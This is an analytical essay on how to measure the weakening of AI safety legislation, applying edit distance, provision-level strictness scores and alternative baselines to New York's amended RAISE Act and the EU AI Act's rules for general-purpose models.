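The San Francisco Public Press counted 455 lines in the amendment that replaced New York's RAISE Act, more than twice the length of the original. The original therefore had at most 227 lines, so at least 228 of the amendment's lines would be new even if it had kept every original line word for word. That puts the change above 50 percent on Dixon and Jones's measure. The true figure must be much higher, because the amendment repealed the old article and replaced it with a new one.

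Comparing the same amendment with California's SB 53 gives a quite different result. The provisions that New York took from SB 53 match the California text by about 95 percent, according to the Public Press, which doesn't explain how it measured the match. The figure covers only the borrowed provisions, not New York's whole law.

New York's law is mostly new text compared with the bill the legislature passed, but it is largely a copy of SB 53. The 95 percent figure is more informative than the line count because it means that the borrowed provisions are roughly as strong as California's, apart from whatever the remaining 5 percent does. An analyst can therefore spend most of the reading time on the parts New York wrote itself.

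Edit distance is less informative for the New York case than for an ordinary amendment. Hermansson and Cross warn that the method suits revised texts, not ones written from scratch. When a state replaces its own wording with another state's, the edit distance is high even where the new wording requires the same thing.

### Amount and direction

Edit distance is symmetric. Changing "must" to "may" takes one edit, and so does the reverse. Dixon and Jones's formula is also symmetric, because swapping the two versions only swaps the added lines with the deleted ones. A bill that became much weaker can therefore have the same score as one that became much stronger.

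The size of an edit can still reasonably be treated as a rough guide to its importance. Hermansson and Cross argue that most edits to a bill have a purpose, because drafting conventions leave few ways to write the same rule and voting procedures make pointless changes hard to pass. Their results match the hand coding, which supports this on average. They name negations and altered numbers as exceptions, since a tiny edit of either kind can have a large effect.

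Larger edits may matter more on average, but many of the disputed edits to AI bills are exceptions, so analysts can't rely on the average for a single law. New York narrowed its rules on incident reports by copying 12 lines from California, according to the Public Press. Those lines are under 3 percent of the amendment, but critics regard them as its most damaging part. A few words added to SB 53 removed its duty to report thefts of model weights that cause no harm. A law can grow longer and require less, because conditions and exceptions add text.

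A long edit can also leave a law's effect unchanged. An EU rule on emissions trading guaranteed fair access for "SMEs covered by the Community scheme", which a later version changed to "small and medium-sized enterprises covered by the EU ETS". The change takes six word edits and alters nobody's rights. Another amendment to the same law used a few words to extend its obligations to shipping companies.

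Some methods also overlook removals. Many researchers track an amendment by searching the final law for its words. Rodilla Lázaro and Casas, in *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, point out that this search fails when an amendment only gives the number of an article to delete, because the amendment contains none of the deleted text. They developed a method based on language models for about 93,000 amendments in the Spanish parliament and checked it against over 5,000 that people had coded by hand. Comparing two full versions of a bill avoids the problem, so it makes sense to work from full texts when a disputed change is a deletion, as with SB 53's audits.

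### Labelling changes automatically

The emissions examples come from *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Yu, Li and Ostarek split six EU laws on the environment, transport and emissions into their smallest complete provisions and matched each provision with its counterpart in the next version, which produced 4,772 pairs. Two annotators independently labelled each pair as no change, syntactic change (new wording with the same meaning), reference update, semantic change (new meaning), addition or deletion, and a third settled disagreements.

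Under their test, an edit is a semantic change if a manufacturer would have to alter its behaviour or its reporting, and a rewording if it could carry on exactly as before. The same test works for AI bills with "developer" in place of "manufacturer". The annotators agreed closely with one another. Only 266 pairs, under 6 percent, were semantic changes, and almost three quarters of the provisions hadn't changed at all.

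Yu and colleagues then tested how well software could reproduce the labels. They scored it with macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every label equal weight, however rare. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 91.6 percent when given the matching pairs of provisions, but 56.8 percent when it also had to find each provision's counterpart in the other version. The best system of any kind scored 60.0 percent on this harder task. Some systems still labelled about 90 percent of cases correctly, but mainly because unchanged provisions and additions are common and easy to spot. On semantic changes alone, which matter most for dilution, the best score was about 50 percent.

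The strongest models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. For a handful of AI laws, an analyst can avoid the weak point by matching the provisions by hand, which takes a few hours for a law the length of New York's, and leaving the labelling to a model. Matching will be hardest where drafters have replaced a whole article, because an old duty may have been split between several new sections or have no counterpart.

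Even perfect labels would not show whether a change strengthened or weakened the text. The annotators' guidelines give a target that rises from 37.5 to 55 percent as an example of a semantic change, and a cut from 55 to 37.5 percent would get the same label.

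## Scoring provisions for strictness: New York's RAISE Act

Strictness scores show whether a provision became weaker or stronger, which edit distance and automatic labels do not. A provision gets a lower score if it demands less than it did before. Readers can check each score against the rule used to assign it.

### Coding a law provision by provision

The coder starts by splitting the law into units. A whole section is usually too large, because it can hold several duties. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a finer division in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), now known as the Institutional Grammar. A complete rule has five parts: the people it applies to, whether they must, may or must not act, the action, the conditions, and the penalty for breaking the rule. New York's duty to report safety incidents splits up like this:

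| Part | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | All developers of frontier models |
| Must or may | Must | Must |
| Action | Report each "safety incident" to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Report each "critical safety incident" to a new state office |
| Conditions | Within 72 hours of learning of it, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
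| Penalty | Fine or court order | Fine, but only for developers with revenue above $500 million |

The duty to report incidents now applies to more developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine correctly lists it among the duties of every frontier developer. The penalty may apply to fewer, because the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under the act itself.

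The coder also needs a codebook, the written rules for turning a provision into a number. Codebooks usually cover who is subject to a rule, what it requires, what triggers it, how precise it is, which exemptions apply and who oversees it. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), a paper on international agreements by Kenneth Abbott and colleagues, uses three broader dimensions: obligation (how firmly a rule binds), precision (how clearly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (how much power outside bodies have to interpret and enforce it). A rule can be high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a duty to be "reasonable" can bind firmly but leave people unsure what it requires.

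Climate policy researchers have had to solve a similar problem, since counting laws gives a small pilot subsidy the same weight as a national carbon price. In *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015) scored each policy on its objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring. Their index separates the number of policies from how demanding each one is.

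Two people then score every provision separately, ideally without knowing which text came first. That is difficult with AI bills because, even if an editor strips out titles, dates and bill numbers and shuffles the provisions, anyone who followed the RAISE Act will recognise "critical safety incident" as California's wording. Coders from outside the field would be better, if the codebook explains enough for them to score the provisions.

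The percentage of matching scores overstates how well coders agree, because two people who both call most changes "weaker" will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 amendments weakened a bill, and they agree on 17, or 85 percent. One said yes 16 times and the other 15 times. By chance, they would both say yes in 60 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.75) and both say no in 5 percent (0.20 × 0.25), for a total of 65 percent agreement. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which is mediocre.

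In its basic form, kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha is usually a better choice for numerical scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For evenly spaced scores, alpha squares the gap between the two coders, so a disagreement of 0 against 3 counts nine times as much as one of 1 against 2. It works with more than two coders and with missing scores. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. A low alpha often means the codebook is vague. If so, the coders discuss the disputed provisions, rewrite the rule and score a fresh sample.

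A lighter check is to have a second person review the first person's work. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws and policies, does this with its summaries. Its entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* has a notice that the second editor's review is still pending. The summary mentions a ban on dangerous releases, which was in the text Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 but has since been removed.

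### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Coders need to be sure which text each score refers to, which is easy to get wrong with the RAISE Act. According to Open States, a bill-tracking site, the Senate bill was first amended on 3 June 2025 and again on 9 June, producing print B. Both houses passed print B three days later, by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to the party totals in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB: The RAISE Act* (2025).

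Print B omits the yearly independent audit required in the version the New York State Senate printed in March 2025. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the report. Print B also omits the March section that would have barred developers from retaliating against employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who warned of serious risks.

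MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published just after the vote, reports both removals. Alex Bores said the employee section was removed because existing labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it.

Cooley's account of the "original" law mixes versions. The audit, the employee section and the $5 million spending threshold for a single model come from the March text, but the $10 million fine comes from print B. A footnote in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* identifies print A of the Assembly bill as the version that passed, although the title of the later amendment refers to print B. One of Mowshowitz's readers could not find a clause that Mowshowitz had quoted because the reader had an older print.

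New York's legislature customarily holds a bill until the governor asks for it, and Hochul received the RAISE Act only on 9 December. Andrew Gounardes introduced the agreed amendment, S. 8828, on 8 January 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026).

The legislature needed to finish the amendment before 19 March, when the June version would take effect. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators were "not doing our jobs correctly" if they missed that date. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, but according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), it reached Hochul only on 20 March, a day after the June version was due to take effect.

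### Scores for the three texts

The scale runs from 0 to 3. A provision scores 0 if it is absent from the text, 1 if it leaves out most of the companies, cases or information it could cover, 2 if it leaves out a smaller part, and 3 if it leaves out nothing substantial. The scores below come from a single reading of the texts, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, and a second coder would probably change several scores by a point.

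| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 | Change after passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 2 | 2 | 2 | Revenue replaces computing cost for the main duties |
| Harm the act aims to prevent | 2 | 1 | 2 | Lower threshold, looser test of cause |
| Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | 3 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| Duty to adopt appropriate safeguards | 3 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
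| Published safety plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | More topics, no minimum standard |
| State access to the full plan | 3 | 3 | 0 | Removed |
| Detailed records of safety tests | 2 | 2 | 0 | Removed |
| Report at each release | 0 | 0 | 2 | New |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 0 | 0 | 2 | New |
| Definition of an incident | 3 | 3 | 1 | Three of four kinds require harm |
| Reporting deadline | 2 | 2 | 3 | 24-hour rule added for imminent danger |
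| Registration of large developers | 0 | 0 | 2 | New |
| Coverage of federal activity | 2 | 3 | 2 | Exemption added |
| Oversight body | 1 | 1 | 3 | New office |
| Penalties | 3 | 3 | 1 | Lower fines, no court orders |
| Start date | 3 | 3 | 2 | January 2027 instead of March 2026 |
| Independent audit | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Protection for employees | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Total (out of 54)** | **37** | **31** | **24** | |

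*Developers covered* is the hardest row to score. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* treats the $500 million revenue test as a narrowing. That is probably right for the safety plan, since a start-up that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue no longer has to write one. But the June text left out any model that cost $100 million or less to train, however capable, unless it was made by *distillation* (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) at a cost of more than $5 million. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that the $100 million threshold would exclude more models as hardware became cheaper. The amended act drops the distillation rule and counts only computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It applies some duties to every developer above the computing threshold. Both texts get a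 2, but a coder focused on the safety plan could reasonably give the amended act a 1.

The *published safety plan* also scores 2 in both texts, for different reasons. Under the June text, the plan had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz thought a company could write a flippant plan, but that the attorney general might then sue. The amended act instead lists ten topics the plan must cover. If a company materially changes the plan, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, and it must explain what it has blacked out. The law still doesn't require the measures in the plan to be adequate. According to Berman and Oberfield, Hochul's signing memo promised frameworks with "standardized criteria", and the list does standardise the topics.

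Neither Cooley nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions two of the removals. The June text let the attorney general and the emergency services division read the plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Under the amended act, a company must keep the unredacted information for five years but has no duty to show it to anyone. The new office could restore some access, because the act lets it consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks.

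The scale leaves out precision because of how the definition of an incident changed. The new wording, "death or bodily injury", is more precise than the June wording, "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", because it is easier to apply. But it also covers far fewer events, and giving a point for precision would hide part of that loss of coverage.

The *federal exemption* is narrower than its name suggests. The March 2025 bill did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but the June text dropped that exception. The amended act instead excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exemption therefore affects safety plans, risk summaries and the two kinds of incident that depend on that definition. A theft of model weights or a loss of control that injures someone is still reportable, because the clauses covering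 those incidents don't use the term "catastrophic risk".

Some provisions also became stricter. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must register every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office must review incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report.

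Besides lowering the threshold of victims, the amendment broadened the definition of harm by dropping a causation test, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Under that test, harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. But the amendment also narrowed the definition by requiring the damage to arise from a single incident and no longer counting a fall in a company's share value as lost property.

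### What the total can support

The governor's rewrite after passage lowered the score from 31 to 24, or by 23 percent. It weakened eight provisions and strengthened six. The bill had already lost 6 points between introduction and passage, mainly because it dropped the audit and the employee section. If Bores was right about existing labor law, the 3 points for the employee section probably overstate that loss, because scoring only the bill's own text misses overlaps with other laws.

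The June text has 13 provisions and the amended text has 12, but their average score fell from 2.4 to 2. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the rewrite lowered obligation while raising precision and delegation. Morrison Foerster writes that the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact", while the Public Press describes the same amendment as dismantling the law's strongest provisions. The first description fits the rows on publication, where the score rose from 2 to 6 with the new reports included, and the second fits the ban and the safeguards duty, where the score fell from 6 to 0.

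The size of the fall also depends on what the coder counts as a provision. The release ban and the safeguards duty both concern unreasonable risk, so a coder could treat them as one provision. The June total would then be 28, and the fall only 14 percent. A coder who left out registration as administrative would compare 31 with 22, a fall of 29 percent. Both choices are defensible, so the coder should decide what to count before scoring.

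Adding up the rows creates a different problem, because it gives every point the same weight. Registration adds 2 points and the narrower definition of an incident removes 2, but few people would consider those changes equally important. Coverage is a single row, although a company the law doesn't cover escapes every duty. A later start date also suspends every duty, but only for about nine and a half months. Dividing 24 by 31 gives 0.77, which measures how much of the scored strictness remains, not how much of the law's value. Judging risk from that ratio requires a weight for each provision.

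### Language models as coders

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a rubric of weighted items, 31 in all. In the safety rubric, testing counts for 25 percent, incident reporting for 15, and audits and whistleblower protection for 10 each.

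Carvão and colleagues built the rubrics from 91 policies, mostly American, and interviews with 24 experts. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the weights rest largely on the researchers' judgement and on how much attention existing policies give each subject. That is a weak basis for judging risk, since a safeguard may get a low weight because legislators have neglected it.

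The tool cuts each document into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts every passage and every rubric item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An item's score is the similarity between its list and that of the closest passage in the document. Carvão and colleagues then applied the method to 883 more documents from AGORA and found the same overlap between goals, especially between safety and national security.

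Six commercial language models also scored policies against the same rubrics: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. As a group, they concentrated their scores on a policy's most obvious theme, which the paper calls flattening. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini gave 100 and 2.5, and Grok gave 100 and 0.

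The commercial models were not necessarily wrong. A competition law may well deserve a score near zero for industrial policy, but the tool rarely gives scores that low. Most of its similarity scores fall between 40 and 65, partly because the method pushes scores toward the middle, as Carvão and colleagues acknowledge. The 20 policies they chose as examples of safety regulation averaged slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The comparison was also uneven, because the prompt limited the commercial models to 35,000 characters of each text, far less than the full Digital Markets Act, while the tool processed whole documents.

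The bigger limit for measuring dilution, which Carvão and colleagues state themselves, is that the tool measures how much a policy emphasises a subject, not whether the policy would work. It also doesn't distinguish between a passage that requires something and one that exempts companies from it. New York's amended act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and that passage could score well on audits even though the act doesn't require any. The safety rubric has no item for a ban on releasing dangerous models, so removing New York's ban might barely change the score.

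The scale for the commercial models is closer to a strictness score, with 25 for a weak or symbolic mention and 100 for a subject that is a central focus with enforceable mandates. But the models applied it very differently. Given the same prompt and the same AI provisions from a US defense authorization act, Gemini scored national security at 71 and DeepSeek scored it at 39. Newer models may agree more closely, and researchers can check by calculating alpha for the models' scores, as they would for human coders.

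A person can score a law with 18 provisions in about a day, so a language model is most useful there as a second coder. It uses the same codebook, with dates and bill numbers removed from the text. Provisions that the model and the human coder score differently are worth rereading.

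## Choosing the text to compare with: the EU's rules for foundation models

New York's RAISE Act lost 7 points on the strictness scale if the comparison starts from the bill both houses passed, and 13 if it starts from the bill as introduced. With the EU's rules for foundation models, whether there was a loss at all depends on the starting text. On these models, the final AI Act is much stronger than the Commission's first proposal but weaker in several places than Parliament's text. It is also stronger than what the three biggest member states asked for about three weeks before the deal.

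### From no rules to two rival texts

According to the law firm CMS, the Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to manage the software's risks and put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. The developer of a general model underlying that software would have had no duties of its own. The business federation BusinessEurope later cited the absence of such duties to argue against adding them.

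The member states started to fill the gap in May 2022, during France's presidency of the Council. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the French draft defined general-purpose systems broadly enough to include open-source software. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written an *implementing act*, a secondary law that sets out how to apply the main one (Council of the EU, 2022).

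Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, point out that a provider could avoid the Council's duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. They attribute the new rules for general-purpose AI to the excitement about ChatGPT. This may explain Parliament's rules, but ChatGPT appeared only six days before the Council adopted its text and half a year after the French draft.

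Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its new Article 28b covered every provider of a foundation model, including those that release a model under an open-source licence. The European Parliament text required them to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
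- achieve "appropriate levels" of safety, cybersecurity, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility (how readily people can correct a model) throughout the model's life, and test extensively for them
- use applicable standards to reduce energy use, and design models so that energy use can be measured
- run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database and keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years

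Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of their copyrighted training data.

Article 28b is a little softer than the list suggests. It mentions independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, introduced by "such as", so a provider could have tested its model entirely in-house. The duty to reduce energy use would not have applied until the relevant standards were published.

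### The negotiations in autumn 2023

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and proposed a tiered compromise. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), all providers of foundation models would document what their models could and couldn't do and prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, also lists red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the presidency proposed on 7 November to give the Commission sole power to enforce some of these duties, including a right to demand access to a model.

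The plan dropped Parliament's risk duties for ordinary foundation models, but it went beyond Article 28b for the most powerful ones by requiring outside checks. The two sides also disagreed over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the act coming into force, and Parliament wanted the criteria in the act itself.

Talks stalled on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. Eight days later they circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), their joint paper asking for "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was a *model card*, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The paper's examples of what to include were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies and red-teaming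 for security.

A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code of conduct. Penalties would come only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and only after an impact assessment. The three governments also opposed having two tiers.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn. That seems a little too strong, because the paper still accepted rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, which is what the French draft of 2022 had covered. But it clearly rejected the Spanish plan and angered Parliament. An unnamed Parliament official called it "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

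Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December, according to JD Supra. The rules for foundation models, now called general-purpose AI models, became Articles 51 to 56 of the act:

- **Article 51** defines the systemic-risk tier. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model there by its own decision, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.
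- **Article 52** lets a provider argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk, and **Article 54** makes providers based outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, has both.
- **Article 53** applies to all providers. They must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models from the documentation, but not from the two copyright duties, and only if they pose no systemic risk.
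- **Article 55** applies to the systemic-risk tier. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists model evaluation with adversarial testing, mitigation of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents and cybersecurity.
- **Article 56** provides for codes of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment that postponed other parts of the act didn't delay them.

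### What lobbyists asked for

The best evidence about lobbying is Google's October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later put online. The paper argued that training computation is a poor guide to risk, because a better algorithm or data set can produce the same performance with fewer operations. It called compulsory external testing before and after release unworkable, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers. It also asked negotiators to drop a separate tier for general-purpose systems used "at scale" and called for a code of practice written with industry.

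Google got some of what it asked for. The final act doesn't require outside testers, has no separate tier for systems used at scale, and relies heavily on a code of practice. But it keeps the computation threshold, and the duties behind the code are binding and carry fines. Google also wanted to disclose how it tested its models but not the results. Article 53 lets the AI Office, which supervises these rules within the Commission, request the results too.

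Other companies and associations took similar positions. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, led 15 groups in asking negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications and not "the underlying technology as such". In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI asked for a narrower definition of a foundation model. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, the French developer Mistral complained about the cost of compliance and the association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers. Bareis says that pressure from Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha led to the three governments' paper.

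Businesses lobbied for different outcomes. Stanford CRFM notes that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted rules for foundation models. The likely reason, according to Bareis, is that without them the costs of compliance would fall on the many smaller businesses that build on those models. Creative industries and several civil society groups also wanted rules.

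To show the scale of the lobbying, Bareis cites Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of more than €97 million a year spent on lobbying the EU institutions, but that sum covers technology lobbying in general. Another of his figures, that industry lobbyists attended 192 of 271 meetings with the Commission, concerns the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The figures make it plausible that companies influenced the AI Act, but they can't show which provisions the lobbying changed. The overlap between Google's requests and the final text is only slightly better evidence, because some member states already held similar views.

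### The final rules against each earlier text

The table has no column for the Commission's proposal because every entry would be "none". "Top tier" means the models that the final act classifies as posing systemic risk.

| Duty | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Left to a later act | All providers, many kinds of risk | None, though model cards describe limits | Top tier only, systemic risks |
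| Testing | Left to a later act | All providers, outside experts optional | Red-teaming as an example for model cards | Top tier only, with adversarial testing |
| Incident reports | None specific to these systems | None in Article 28b | None | Top tier only |
| Cybersecurity | Left to a later act | All providers | Model cards address security | Top tier only, including physical infrastructure |
| Energy | None | Measure use, and reduce it once standards exist | None | Document use |
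| Copyright | None | Generative models: summary of protected training data | None | All providers: compliance policy and summary of all training content |
| Who is covered | General-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses | Every foundation model, open source included | Every foundation model | Every general-purpose model, with fewer duties for open models and more for the top tier |

The final act is clearly stronger than the 2021 proposal. It is also stronger than the three governments' paper on every duty, at least for the top tier, and covers about as many developers as the paper would have. It provides for fines without an observation period, though the fines have applied only since August 2026, a year after the duties. The Council's text is harder to compare because most of its content was still to be written. A demanding implementing act might have gone further than the final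 law for some systems, but the text did not guarantee that.

How much the final law weakens Parliament's text depends on the model. For a closed model trained with 10^26 operations, most of the duties in Article 28b still apply. The developer no longer needs to run a quality management system or work on interpretability, and it only has to document its energy use. (Prighter, a compliance company, says an estimate is enough.) It also has to report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not require, and its copyright duties are broader. For a closed model trained with 10^24 operations, the duties on risk, testing and cybersecurity no longer apply unless the Commission places the model in the top tier. If that smaller model is open source, few duties remain apart from those on copyright.

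Someone worried mainly about disasters caused by the largest models could therefore conclude that the final act kept most of Parliament's protection, while someone worried about discrimination by mid-sized models would find most of it gone. Google had warned that a threshold would leave out "less powerful but potentially unsafe models", though it was arguing against the threshold, not for covering more models. Arda criticises the open-source exemption.

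Which models fall in the top tier can also change without a new law. If the 10^25 threshold stays fixed, more models will cross it each year as developers use more computation. But Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the act's recitals define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep pace with those models, fewer developers will have the stricter duties. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, lists the link between systemic risk and high capability among the difficulties of the deal.

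### Six possible baselines

An analyst could reasonably compare an enacted law with any of six baselines, which suit different purposes. In the EU case, almost every baseline gives a different result.

| Baseline | What it helps to find out | Result for the EU's foundation-model rules |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | What the whole legislative process added or removed | Large gain |
| Strongest draft | How much protection negotiators gave up | Loss, mostly for models below the top tier |
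| Last public draft | What changed in closed negotiations | The same loss, if Parliament's text counts as the last public draft |
| Text passed by the legislature | What the executive changed afterwards | No real equivalent |
| Outcome expected at the time | Whether the law turned out better or worse than informed people expected | Depends on the date |
| No law | Whether the law is worth having | Gain |

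The **first draft** is the easiest to identify, and most of the EU studies based on edit distance use it. It is a poor baseline for measuring dilution when the technology changes during the negotiations. The Commission wrote its proposal well before ChatGPT, so the omission of foundation models probably shows little about how much protection the Commission would have wanted in 2023.

Critics usually compare the final law with the **strongest draft**, but often no single text is the strongest on everything. Parliament's text was the most demanding on foundation models in general, while the Spanish plan was stricter on outside checks of the top ones. The Commission's first draft had the strictest wording on high-risk systems, requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" with no allowance for cost. Parliament softened this to what was reasonable.

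Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, think the softer wording is better. They report that when EU rules for medical devices ruled out economic considerations, some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. An analyst who combines the strictest version of each provision from different drafts also ends up with a law that nobody proposed and that might not have worked.

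Which text is the **last public draft** depends on whether leaked drafts count. Parliament's position was the last full text that an institution adopted before the deal, but journalists and campaigners obtained several later ones. One of them, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, two days before the deal. It already excused open-source models from all but a few named duties, much as the final act does. The open-source exemption is therefore one of the largest losses when the final act is compared with Parliament's text, though it barely changed from the leaked one.

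The **text passed by the legislature** is the right baseline for judging the effect of Governor Kathy Hochul's intervention in New York, where she negotiated changes after both houses had voted. In the EU, Parliament and the Council vote on a text they have already agreed, so the passed text is usually the same as the final one.

If the AI Act is compared with **no law**, its gain is only what it adds to existing rules and to any voluntary commitments companies might have kept. The three governments' paper lists EU laws that already applied to AI products, including those on data privacy and terrorist content.

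For most purposes, it makes sense to report how the final text compares with having no law, alongside one other comparison. A legislator deciding whether to accept a weakened bill needs to compare it with no law, but a voter who wants to know whether a governor or a lobby damaged the bill needs to compare it with a draft from just before they intervened.

### Opening bids and expected outcomes

Sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, because they know the other side will demand cuts. Suppose two legislators both want a law that would prevent 10 units of harm. One introduces that bill and passes it unchanged. The other introduces a bill that would prevent 20 units, expecting to lose half, and ends up with a law that prevents 10. Both laws give the public the same protection, but compared with their first drafts, the first has a retained value of 1 and the second 0.5. The second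 looks diluted only because its sponsor asked for more at the start to leave room for bargaining.

It is hard to tell from a text whether it was an opening bid. Parliament knew it would have to negotiate with the Council, which gave it a reason to ask for a lot in Article 28b. On the other hand, its vote was lopsided. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, also said in mid-November that leaving the rules to later acts was "not the desired scenario", but a negotiator would probably say this whether or not Article 28b was an opening bid.

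One way around the problem is to compare the law with the *expected outcome*, the average of the outcomes that seemed possible at the time, weighted by probability. In the invented figures below, an analyst estimates how much harm each outcome would prevent and how likely it looked before and after the three governments' paper.

| Outcome | Harm prevented | Probability on 1 November | Probability on 20 November |
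|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's text | 20 | 15% | 5% |
| Tiered compromise | 14 | 75% | 45% |
| Self-regulation | 4 | 5% | 35% |
| No law | 0 | 5% | 15% |
| **Expected outcome** | | **13.7** | **8.7** |

The expected outcome on 20 November is 20 × 0.05 + 14 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.15 = 8.7 units. If the final law prevents 13 units, its retained value is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 compared with Parliament's text. Compared with the expected outcome, its retained value is about 0.95 on 1 November and 1.5 on 20 November.

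To see how this corrects for opening bids, suppose Parliament had padded its text so that it would prevent 30 units, with everything else unchanged. The value retained relative to Parliament's text would drop from 0.65 to 0.43, although the final law would be the same. The expected outcome on 20 November would rise only from 8.7 to 9.2, because hardly anyone thought the full text would pass. The rise would be even smaller in practice, since a padded text is less likely to pass.

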